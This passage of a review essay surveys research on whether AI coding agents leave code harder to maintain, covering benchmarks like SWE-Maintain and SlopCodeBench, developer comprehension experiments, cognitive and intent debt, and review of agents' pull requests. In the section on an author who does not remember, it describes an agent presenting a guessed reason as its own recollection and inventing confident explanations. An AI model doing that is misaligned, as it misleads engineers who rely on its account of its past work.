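*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026) avoids the reconstruction problem by using changes that actually followed one another. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. An agent makes all three changes in order, building on its own work. The agent also attempts the second and third changes starting from the developers' code.

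The study tested five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Over 1,996 paired attempts, agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% range 4.1 to 7.2). Success rates fell for all ten combinations of system and model. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the own-code attempts succeeded 1.8 percentage points more often, so luck is unlikely to explain the later losses.

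In 68% of the later attempts, the agent's own code was already failing tests from an earlier change. In one project, Claude Code had to make a program accept text in a new way. Its code split the text into lines and lost the line endings, which made hidden tests fail. For the next task, the agent copied the same method into another function and failed again. It solved that task when it started from the developers' code instead.

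The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all the earlier tests. In 619 such attempts where the next task was not already done, agents completed the new task without breaking earlier work 57.0% of the time when starting from their own code and 54.3% when starting from the developers' code. The 95% range for the difference runs from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better with the agents' own code.

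The paper describes the failing tests as the debt that agents leave behind. By the 2016 Dagstuhl definition, most of them are defects rather than debt, because the program already does the wrong thing. In 28% of the attempts that began with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next task started without a feature it might need. SWE-Maintain probably overstates how often agents would leave failing tests behind at a company, because its agents never saw the tests for their earlier tasks. A real project usually keeps such tests and runs them after every change.

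CodeThread found a disadvantage even though its agents' code passed the existing tests. The reconstruction problem may explain this. The second task in CodeThread also builds directly on the rewritten functions, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain did not depend on earlier ones. The newer models in SWE-Maintain may simply write better code. GPT-5 had no overall disadvantage in CodeThread either.

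One case in SWE-Maintain looks like debt in working code. Claude Code had to make a scheduling program run on Python 3. The developer had defined replacements for some outdated names once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the places its task involved. Its version passed the tests for that change and the next one. When later code from the project's history used the missing names, 8 of 10 tests failed. The developers had written that later code assuming their own replacements were in place, so the test was hard on the agent, but a company's engineers could easily make the same assumption.

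The researchers also checked whether six properties of the earlier changes predicted when an agent would fail on its own working code but succeed on the developers'. These included the size of the changes, the cognitive complexity of the changed code and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None predicted these failures, but there were only 36 of them. Lower complexity was associated with the 53 cases in which an agent succeeded on its own code but failed on the developers', so complexity scores may help predict when agents' code is easier for them to build on.

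### Agents that extend their own programs

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain both start with software that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), first released in March, has agents build programs from nothing and then extend them. It contains 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages, with 196 stages in total. The instructions describe only what the program should accept and produce, so the agent has to choose the design. At each later stage, the agent gets its earlier code and the new requirements but no record of its previous session.

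In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers Python files and simple text patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version has to rewrite much of it later.

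Orlanski's team measured two kinds of decay. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function has a mass that depends on its cyclomatic complexity (CC) and its length:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20, which gives it a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. It also has ten functions of 25 lines with a CC of 4, each with a mass of 20. The total mass is 400 and the erosion is 0.5. If the agent adds a feature to the large function, which grows to 144 lines and a CC of 30, the function's mass rises to 360 and the erosion to 0.64. If the agent instead writes the feature as two more small functions, the erosion falls to 0.45.

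Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once:

verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a pattern ÷ all lines

The researchers tested 15 models from six providers, including Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 at the first stage to 23.7 at the last.

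In a program that Opus 4.7 wrote, the main function grew from 38 lines and a CC of 13 to 240 lines and a CC of 92. The first version used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the last stage, the agent had replaced this with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. An engineer who wanted to change how the program reads options would have to edit all seven pairs.

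The programs also worked less well as they grew. The share that passed all the tests of explicitly stated requirements fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. No model completed any problem without an error at some stage. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of the stages.

### Are people's programs any better?

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects whose history mostly predates coding agents. The projects' average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68, and their average verbosity was 0.19, compared with the agents' 0.44. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars scored about the same as famous ones, so the gap isn't just due to comparing agents with elite teams.

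People's code also decays. Verbosity rose over time in 68% of the human projects, not far below the agents' 75.5%, although erosion rose in only 53%. The paper also reports that agents' erosion grows five times as fast per step, but the steps aren't comparable. An agent's step adds a substantial set of features, while a human step is the gap between two commits sampled from the project, which could be a day or a year apart.

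The human sample doesn't include solutions to the same 36 problems. Most of those problems involve command-line tools, whose code naturally has many branches because it has to read options and choose between commands. The human sample includes scientific libraries and web frameworks. The difference in level is large enough that it probably reflects something real about how agents extend programs, but its size is uncertain because the programs differ.

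Newer models have improved on verbosity more than on anything else. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, a leaderboard from a company that helped to fund the benchmark, includes these results:

| Model and effort setting | Stages passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
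| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra writes code that is less verbose than that of the average human project, but its erosion is still well above the human average. The small gain in fully correct stages is surprising, given how much these models have improved elsewhere. One possible reason is that the hidden tests cover cases the instructions don't spell out, so even a much better programmer would sometimes guess wrong.

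### Why the scores rise without predicting failure

SlopCodeBench's results are compatible with CodeThread's finding that complexity did not predict failure. Although SlopCodeBench seems to show that complexity matters, its scores are also weak predictors of whether the next change will work. Orlanski's team calculated how strongly several measures of a program correlated with the pass rate and dollar cost of the next stage.

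| Measure of the current program | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Average cyclomatic complexity | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts failure. The researchers tried nine versions of the formula, with different thresholds and weights for length, and the best reached only −0.14. Line count predicted failure better than all nine, and it also beat most of the measures in the comparison with human experts.

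Erosion and pass rates can both get worse over time without one causing the other. Later stages have more requirements, and a program must still pass the tests from all the earlier ones, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. To isolate the effect of erosion, researchers would have to give agents the same late stage twice, once with their own program and once with a tidier one that behaves identically. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain include such a comparison, but SlopCodeBench does not.

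SlopCodeBench's experiment with prompts comes closest to testing whether tidier code makes agents' next change more likely to work. The researchers told some agents to avoid overlong functions, heavy nesting and unnecessary checks. Average erosion in GPT 5.5's programs fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but the share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion were a major cause of failure, removing more than half of it should have helped. The extra instructions may have distracted the agents from the task, so this isn't a clean test, but the result doesn't support the idea that tidier code helps.

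The instructions did little to stop the decay either. Programs written with them started out tidier, then mostly got worse at about the same rate as without them. Of the three models tested, only GPT 5.4 finished with tidier code than it started with.

CodeThread was less likely than SlopCodeBench to find an effect because it compared two versions of a few functions after a single step, when their complexity could not differ much. An agent may handle a function with a cyclomatic complexity of 12 as easily as one with 9 and still struggle with one of 92.

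The link with cost fits the debt metaphor better. The average cost of a stage grew 2.2 times from the first to the last, and larger programs were more expensive to extend. Some of that would happen even with perfect code, because agents have more to read in a bigger program and later stages require more work. In SWE-Maintain, where agents did the same task from two starting points, those that succeeded from both used only about 3% more tokens on their own code, which could be chance. So there is good evidence that larger programs cost more for agents to extend, but little evidence that messier ones do after accounting for size.

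### CodeHealth and safe refactoring

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* reports a more favourable result for a quality score, CodeHealth. The study used 5,000 short Python programs from coding competitions, half of them healthy by CodeHealth's threshold of 9. Models refactored each program, and the researchers ran its tests to see whether it still worked.

Five open models of moderate size all broke healthy programs less often than unhealthy ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, the most reliable, broke 19% of the healthy programs and 28% of the unhealthy ones. Google's Gemma 3 broke 44% and 59%. The other three models were GLM-4, IBM's Granite 4.0 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

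The difference was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 13% and 16%, and for Claude Code running the same model, at 4% and 5%. Neither gap was statistically significant, but the researchers gave these two only 1,000 programs because of the cost, so they could have missed a modest effect. Claude Code was reliable partly because it did less. In most of the programs it left working, it had mainly renamed variables and tidied the layout, which didn't change the CodeHealth score.

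Even for the five smaller models, CodeHealth was a weak predictor for individual programs. When the researchers combined it with length and a measure of how predictable the code was to each model, the AUC was 0.54 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. CodeHealth contributed the most, and the researchers present it as a much better predictor than length. But every program in the sample had between 60 and 120 lines, so length could make little difference. Two of the four researchers also work for CodeScene.

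The narrow range of lengths is also a strength, because it means size can't explain much of the link between CodeHealth and broken programs. The difficulty of the problem might explain much of it, since a hard competition problem tends to produce tangled solutions and also leaves more ways for a refactoring to go wrong. CodeThread rules this out by comparing two solutions to the same problem, which may be why it found no such link.

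The paper recommends starting AI work in healthy code and expecting more human involvement elsewhere. This is sensible for small models, but there is little evidence that it applies to stronger ones. The sample also had too few programs scoring below 7 to show how any of the models would perform on seriously unhealthy code.

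## Who understands the code: experiments on developers and generated programs

A person or an agent can make a change that passes every test without understanding the program. Completion times and success rates therefore don't show whether anyone understands AI-written code. Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that this understanding, which he called the theory of the program, is the main thing programmers produce. He considered the code and its documentation secondary.

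Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For a billing program, that means knowing which business practice each part serves, why the programmers wrote it that way, and where a new tax rule would fit best. Naur held that documents can't fully convey this knowledge. To fit a new rule in well, a programmer has to notice which existing feature it resembles, and Naur thought written criteria couldn't capture such resemblances any more than they could capture the likeness between two faces.

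His main example is a compiler that one group of programmers wrote and a second group set out to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's advice. In several major cases they still proposed patches that ignored facilities the documents described at length and that would have ruined the simplicity of the design. The first group spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

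This evidence is thin. Naur complained that nobody had tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but he based his own view on two cases he had seen or heard about. The compiler case still shows what we would miss by testing only whether code works. Naur pointed out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all behave correctly, but only someone who has the theory can tell which ones suit the design.

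Naur called a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice it is dead only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought it "strictly impossible" to revive the theory from documents alone, and he advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

### An author who answers but does not remember

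By Naur's standard, the billing module may have been dead from its first day. While the agent was working, it could have explained, justified and changed its code, which is most of what Naur asked of a programmer, although he believed that only people could hold a theory. When the session ended, anything the agent had worked out about the discounts but not written down was lost, and the colleague who gave it the task had never known the reasons either.

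Software teams have always lost the people who wrote their code, but a programmer who has left the company may still answer questions, and one who has forgotten the code may remember it on rereading it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One practitioner writes that the knowledge in an AI session is "simply gone" once the session ends, whereas a departing engineer's understanding survives in memory, notes and chat history.

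In some ways, losing the original author matters less when that author was an agent. The engineer can question a new session at any hour, and it will read the whole module before replying. It may well explain what the module does better than a colleague who last saw the code eight months ago.

When she asks why the third copy rounds down, the new session has only the files that she has, so it infers a likely reason from them. It may phrase that inference as a memory, such as "I rounded down to match the customer's contract". People also fill gaps in their memory with plausible reasons, but a colleague's half-memory of a customer's call is some evidence that the call took place, whereas the agent's answer is evidence only of what the code suggests. Another practitioner in the review warns that AI may invent a confident reason instead of answering that it doesn't know.

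The engineer should therefore ask for something she can check, such as a clause in the contract or an earlier commit. An explanation that leads her to the right clause is equally good no matter who gives it. She could also give the agent the original request several more times. If some of the new versions round up and others round down, the odd copy was probably an accident.

*Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two roundtables held that year in Singapore and New York. Industry participants said they increasingly keep specifications, prompts and records of agents' steps alongside the code. Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray think these could help developers recover lost understanding.

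These records are still documents, so Naur's objection applies to them, and they are useful only to the extent that they contain reasons. The prompt for the billing module contains almost nothing about rounding. The log might show that the agent read a contract just before it wrote the third copy, which would nearly settle the question. If the log shows only that the agent wrote the line without comment, it would still help, because the engineer could stop searching for a reason and ask the company to choose a rule.

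### Errors planted in self-written, generated and unseen code

People may not fully understand generated code even minutes after producing it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each solution was a single method. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third.

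The researchers then planted errors, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. Each program that a participant had produced contained four of these errors, and a ready-made solution to the third task contained five. The participants had not known this was coming, so they had no special reason to study their code.

| | Own code | Code produced with the model | Unseen code |
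|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, adjusted | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marked errors that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Found errors that people said they spotted from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

According to the paper's summary, people were 20% faster with their own code than with generated code and found 11% more errors. The 11% is a relative increase, equal to 8.5 percentage points. The researchers tested the time per error found, using a statistical model that adjusted for the task, the order and the participants' experience. They did not test the differences in speed and errors separately.

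On that measure, people took 21.7% less time with their own code than with generated code, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.043, 95% range 1% to 38%). They took 52.3% less time with generated code than with unseen code, a much clearer difference (range 40% to 62%). People who had prompted a model and got its code working therefore understood that code far better than someone new to it would, and probably somewhat less well than if they had written it.

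Part of the advantage came from memory, as the last row of the table shows. Remembering a line helps a few minutes later, but an engineer who returns after eight months will have forgotten most of the text, whoever wrote it. The experiment can't show whether the gap would shrink as people forgot both programs, or grow because they remembered the ideas behind their own code for longer.

Using the model still saved time in this setting. Participants took 14 minutes 31 seconds to write a program with it and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. They then spent half a minute longer searching for errors, so it would take about 20 searches to use up the ten minutes saved. They also missed roughly one more planted error for every three programs, and in a real billing system, the harm from one missed error could far outweigh that saving.

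Participants did not spend the time they saved on extra checking. Screen recordings showed about as much testing with the model as without it, and ten people said they checked the generated code only superficially. One deliberately took on technical debt, remarking that any trouble was "a problem for my future self".

The chat model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model that the researchers ran themselves with reasoning turned off. Given only the task description, it failed the grading task on the first attempt in all ten trials. Participants therefore had to correct some of its work, and may have learned the code by correcting it. A stronger model might leave people knowing less about the code, though it might also write code closer to what they expect.

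Participants who kept more of the model's lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error. A developer who has an agent write all the code might therefore understand it even less. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and participants chose how much to rely on the model.

### What happened when students used an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe on a board of 25 squares. Half had an agent, running GPT-4.1, that edited their code for them. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

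The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time than those with the chatbot, but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed. The gap was more than 0.8 of a standard deviation, so the average chatbot user outscored nearly four fifths of the agent users.

Next, everyone had 20 minutes to extend their own game, with only the chatbot to help. They had to add a reset button, colour the symbols and introduce a new way to win. The agent users did about as well as the others. The researchers' explanation is that starting with better code made up for understanding it less. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse on the extension.

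That last comparison may partly reflect skill, because a student who builds an equally good game with only the chatbot is probably a better programmer, and a short background quiz may not fully correct for this. The experiment shows most directly that better starting code made up for weaker understanding, at least for a small game that the student had just finished.

Students who used AI also remembered less of their code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 programming students had to recall a line from their own submission. Straight after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could do so accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. However, a programmer can understand a program well without being able to quote it.

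In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 people, mostly freelance or professional developers, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI, and the group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). The paper reports this difference as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The group with the assistant also did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

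The largest gap was in debugging questions. The people without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. The study came from Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so commercial interest would have favoured the opposite result. But a developer could know a library without knowing their own program, or the reverse.

### The studies that found no clear difference

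In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar 3,818-line web application, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. The students worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but their scores on questions about the application showed no detectable difference (p = 0.59).

This is weak evidence that Copilot does no harm. Everyone used Copilot second, after spending half an hour in the same application and answering one set of questions about it. That familiarity should have raised their scores the second time even if Copilot had no effect, so it could have hidden a drop caused by Copilot. With 15 people, the study also had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

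Oertel's paper also cites an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 developers showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. However, the developers who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere. An average could hide this difference, because some people use AI to avoid thinking about a problem and others use it to ask questions.

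The null results therefore contradict the others less than they seem to. People who have AI write most of their code remember and understand less of it soon afterwards. The evidence that this makes their later work slower or worse is much weaker, and all the programs in these experiments were small.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, describes a student team that stalled in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* uses the story to introduce a model with three kinds of debt.

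| | Where the problem lies | What it limits | Typical signs | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical debt** | Code | How the system can change | Code smells, shortcuts in the architecture | Refactoring, tests, code review |
| **Cognitive debt** | People | How well a team can reason about a change | Reluctance to touch the code, surprising results, reliance on one or two people | Walkthroughs, pair programming, writing a feature again |
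| **Intent debt** | Missing or outdated records | Whether the system still does what people meant it to do | Behaviour that differs from what stakeholders expect, agents that need repeated clarification | Decision records, tests that state a purpose |

In the billing module, the copied rounding rule is technical debt, the engineer's uncertainty about it is cognitive debt, and the missing reason for the third copy is intent debt. In Storey's model, each kind can make the others worse. Because nobody recorded the reason, the engineer can't form an accurate picture of the module. If she works around the third copy instead of changing it, she adds a fourth version of the rule, which makes the module even harder for the next person to follow. She also can't leave that person a useful record, because she doesn't know the reason for the third copy.

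The distinction is useful because fixing one kind of debt may not fix another. Merging the copies, for example, would not supply the missing reason. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt through automatic refactoring and testing, but expects the other two kinds to grow.

So far the model rests mostly on argument and on cases like the student team's. Storey defines cognitive debt as something a whole team has, since no single person needs to understand an entire system. The experiments above tested people individually, but a developer who can't explain a module adds little to the team's debt if a colleague can.

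Practitioners' accounts mostly support Storey's description, but they are not independent of it. Of the 76 sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, 16 appeared in March 2026, the month after Storey published a widely read post on cognitive debt. Storey also co-wrote the review. The reviewers excluded articles that only restated the post, and they did not count how many sources mentioned each problem because people who write such articles may not be typical.

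The accounts are most useful for their detail. One engineer describes a ten-minute fix that turns into a four-hour investigation because nobody understands the system any more. Others say they avoid parts of a program they no longer trust. Several disagree about how new these problems are, and one calls them a human problem that AI amplifies.

Most of their remedies are meant to make people think before they merge code. Some developers never generate more code than they can review in one sitting, and one has set up an agent that quizzes developers about generated code and blocks the change until they can explain it. Others have two developers retype and discuss a complicated generated algorithm together. The review lists these practices but does not test whether they work.

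### Design records and guided code tours

An architectural decision record is a short note of what a team decided, why, and which alternatives it rejected. Teams should write the note when they make the decision. For the billing module, two sentences about rounding and the name of the customer would have been enough.

Records also go out of date. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype meant to help with this. A developer marks important points in a project, such as a user's need, a design decision, a piece of code, a test or an unanswered question, and writes a few words about each. The developer then arranges some of them into a guided tour, with commentary explaining how they connect. An AI assistant looks for descriptions that no longer match the code and suggests recent work to add. By default a person writes the explanations, because Storey believes the effort of writing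 them produces much of the understanding.

Storey's use of the tool shows how quickly a record can become outdated. In one evening of work with AI, Storey made more than 20 commits to the project, which included adding a separate site and database for each team of students on a course, and recorded none of this work. The next day, the assistant compared the commits with the project's records. The first item it listed was a design decision that contradicted a record still marked as accepted. A new colleague who trusted the records would have believed the opposite of what the code did.

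Even then, Storey put off the correction for some days and found it tedious, but it helped when Storey returned to the project some weeks later. This is the experience of one person, who also designed the tool, and Storey says nobody has yet shown that the tours reduce cognitive or intent debt. The planned evaluation will compare tours written by people with tours written by AI, and will count the effort of keeping them up to date.

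The comparison matters because an agent can produce a tour of a whole program in minutes. Storey cites an earlier study by Balfroid and colleagues in which language models wrote such tours, which could be repetitive and too focused on small details. Better models may fix that, but they could still record only the reasons they can find, and nobody at the company would learn anything by writing the tour.

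### What is the principal, and can reading repay it?

Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. The closest equivalent to a principal is the work it would take for someone to learn what the team needs to know. Both the team's understanding and the understanding its work requires can change while the code stays the same. If one of the two people who understand the billing system resigns, the debt rises immediately. If the company decides to retire the system next month, most of the debt disappears, even though nobody has learned anything.

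This debt doesn't behave like a loan, and no tool can measure its principal from the source code. The practitioners suggest indirect signs, such as how long a team takes to recover from a failure, or what share of a system's rules have no known reason. One of them admits that these figures don't measure understanding itself. A more direct proposal is to check every quarter whether two engineers can explain each file that changes often. A team could also time how long someone takes to learn a file that nobody can explain, which would give a rough estimate of the principal for that file. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against scoring individuals, because that would give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

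The interest is easier to observe. Oertel's participants spent an extra half minute searching generated code, which is a small, direct measurement of it. The gain is also clear, since they had saved ten minutes beforehand. The word "debt" fits well in those two respects.

Developers can recover more understanding of a small program by reading its code than Naur would have expected. Oertel's participants found two thirds of the errors in code they had never seen, in about four minutes. The developers who inherited RecipeFinder changed it successfully without speaking to its authors. However, neither experiment could have detected the problem with Naur's compiler, where the proposed changes clashed with the original design, and both used programs small enough to read in one sitting.

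There is less evidence on whether people who generate code can make up the difference by studying it afterwards. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, two people had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. They averaged 86% on the quiz, while four who only had the assistant write the code averaged 39%. In Balepur's experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 63.5% on the questions about their code, slightly below the 65.4% of those who pasted the task description into their prompts. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 77.7%, but they had also done better on the background quiz, and they still scored below the average chatbot user.

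In Qiao's study, the students who understood the application better looked back 4.7 times as often as the others at code they had just written. But all of these people chose their own way of working, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out about Shen and Tamkin's groups, so careful people may both check more and understand more. To find out whether reading generated code improves understanding, researchers would have to let everyone generate code with an agent, randomly assign half of them to study it, and test both groups weeks later.

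Storey also suggests repaying the debt by having an agent rewrite a feature with different tests or a different design. This resembles Naur's advice to start afresh, which now takes little work. It also recalls Cunningham's view that a team repays its debt by learning, although he wanted programmers to put their understanding into the code, and here they have to get their understanding from it. A rewrite helps only if people make the design decisions themselves, because if they accept the second version as readily as the first, they won't understand either.

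Intent debt fits the debt metaphor least well. The billing engineer can learn from the code how each copy rounds and which invoices it affects. If a contract explains the third copy, she can find the contract, record the reason and clear the debt. But if the agent rounded down for no reason that anyone would endorse, the company has no lost understanding to recover. Somebody has to decide for the first time how to round, perhaps after calling the customer, and no estimate of repair time could have included that decision.

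## Agents' pull requests under human review

When an agent's pull request contains something odd, such as an unusual rounding rule in a billing module, a reviewer can ask about it while the answer is still easy to find, and can reject the change. But nobody seems to have tested directly whether reviewers notice when a change will make a program harder to maintain. Researchers have measured the flaws in agents' pull requests, the tone of reviewers' comments and how much review takes place, but they haven't linked particular flaws to what reviewers did about them.

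### Redundant code and friendly comments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Code, Less Reuse* that agents rewrite logic the project already contains, yet reviewers respond more positively to agents' code than to people's.

Tools that look for matching text can miss a new function that does the same job as an old one in different words. The researchers therefore used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that functions with similar jobs get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For each pull request, the researchers compared every new function with every function already in the project:

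redundancy score = highest similarity between any new function and any existing one

If a pull request adds two functions, and their closest matches have similarities of 0.35 and 0.82, its score is 0.82. The researchers left out functions that the pull request had only moved or renamed. Because the comparisons take a lot of computing, they scored only the 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's, a ratio of 1.87.

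Agents and people differed very little on the standard measures. Across 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, they added about the same number of lines on average. Only 11 of more than 22,000 file changes added highly complex code, and people made six of those.

The redundancy averages are surprisingly low for a measure that keeps the closest match in a whole project, possibly because pull requests with no new functions count as zero. The paper doesn't explain how it scores them. If they do count as zero, agents could get a higher average just by adding functions more often. Suppose every pull request with a new function scored 0.6, whoever wrote it. The two averages would follow if 48% of agents' pull requests and 26% of people's added a function, even though the agents' functions were no more redundant. The claim that agents duplicate code is still plausible, and 43.1% of the professionals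 whom Jahan and colleagues surveyed reported the problem, but the ratio of 1.87 may exaggerate the difference.

Huang and colleagues measured the tone of people's review comments with a model that sorts text into six emotions and neutral. Most comments were neutral. Agents' pull requests drew more neutral, joyful and sad comments, while people's drew more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so redundancy builds up unnoticed.

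Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the redundancy scores come from one project, the tone scores come from all of them, and the researchers compared only group averages. The averages could look the same even if reviewers at crewAI had objected to every duplicate.

Tone is also a poor sign of whether a reviewer has noticed a problem. A reviewer who spots duplicated code can respond with a neutral comment such as "We already have a function for this, please call it." Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry with an agent. A better test would check whether reviewers of the most redundant pull requests asked for existing code to be reused, and whether projects rejected those pull requests more often.

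### Flaws that projects merged anyway

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, studied 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects. They ran SonarQube on each project just before and just after the merge.

The totals below come from adding up the paper's results for five agents.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one new issue | 190 of 1,210 (15.7%) |
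| New issues | 1,190 |
| Code smells among them | 1,059 |
| Estimated repair time | 145 hours |

Repair time averaged about seven minutes per pull request. The issues were very concentrated, with a single pull request from Cursor accounting for 233 of them. Differences between the agents largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how many lines each had changed.

The most common smells were repeated pieces of text (212), functions with too much cognitive complexity (157) and unused parameters (114). A reviewer might sensibly let a repeated piece of text pass. The 23 function calls with the wrong number of arguments are harder to excuse, but, like the undefined names in Liu's study, they are defects rather than technical debt.

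About 84% of the agents' bug fixes that Cynthia and colleagues studied introduced no quality problems that SonarQube could detect, although they say such fixes frequently introduce problems. The study has no comparison group of human-written fixes, so it can't show whether 16% is unusual. It also doesn't show what reviewers missed, because some projects may have merged changes without human review, and reviewers may have had other flaws removed before the merge. Researchers could measure those removals by analysing the first version of each pull request as well as the merged one.

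### More code than people can read

Reviewers can't object to code they haven't read. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes an extreme case from early 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux.

The project's history contains far more code than that. Liu and colleagues report 3,957 commits by Claude and nearly 500,000 added lines within a few weeks. The line total counts every addition, presumably including lines that agents later rewrote or deleted.

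The next table estimates how long a person would need to read all this. It assumes 400 lines an hour, a round figure for illustration, not a measured rate. It also assumes eight hours of review a week, the middle of the 6 to 10 hours that the median developer reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). That study drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. The last row is a case from Jahan and colleagues, whose interviewee had generated the code in five days.

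| Code | Lines | Hours to read once | Weeks at 8 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished compiler | 100,000 | 250 | 31 |
| Every line added to the compiler | 500,000 | 1,250 | 156 |
| One developer's five days with AI | 65,000 | 163 | 20 |

That developer said that after two weeks of review, they still hadn't looked at every file. This is consistent with the assumed reading rate but doesn't confirm it. At twice that rate, reading the compiler's full history would still take 625 hours.

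METR has paid developers $50 to $150 an hour. At those rates, reading the finished compiler once would cost $12,500 to $37,500, which could easily be more than it cost to write. Reading every added line would cost at least three times as much as writing all of them did.

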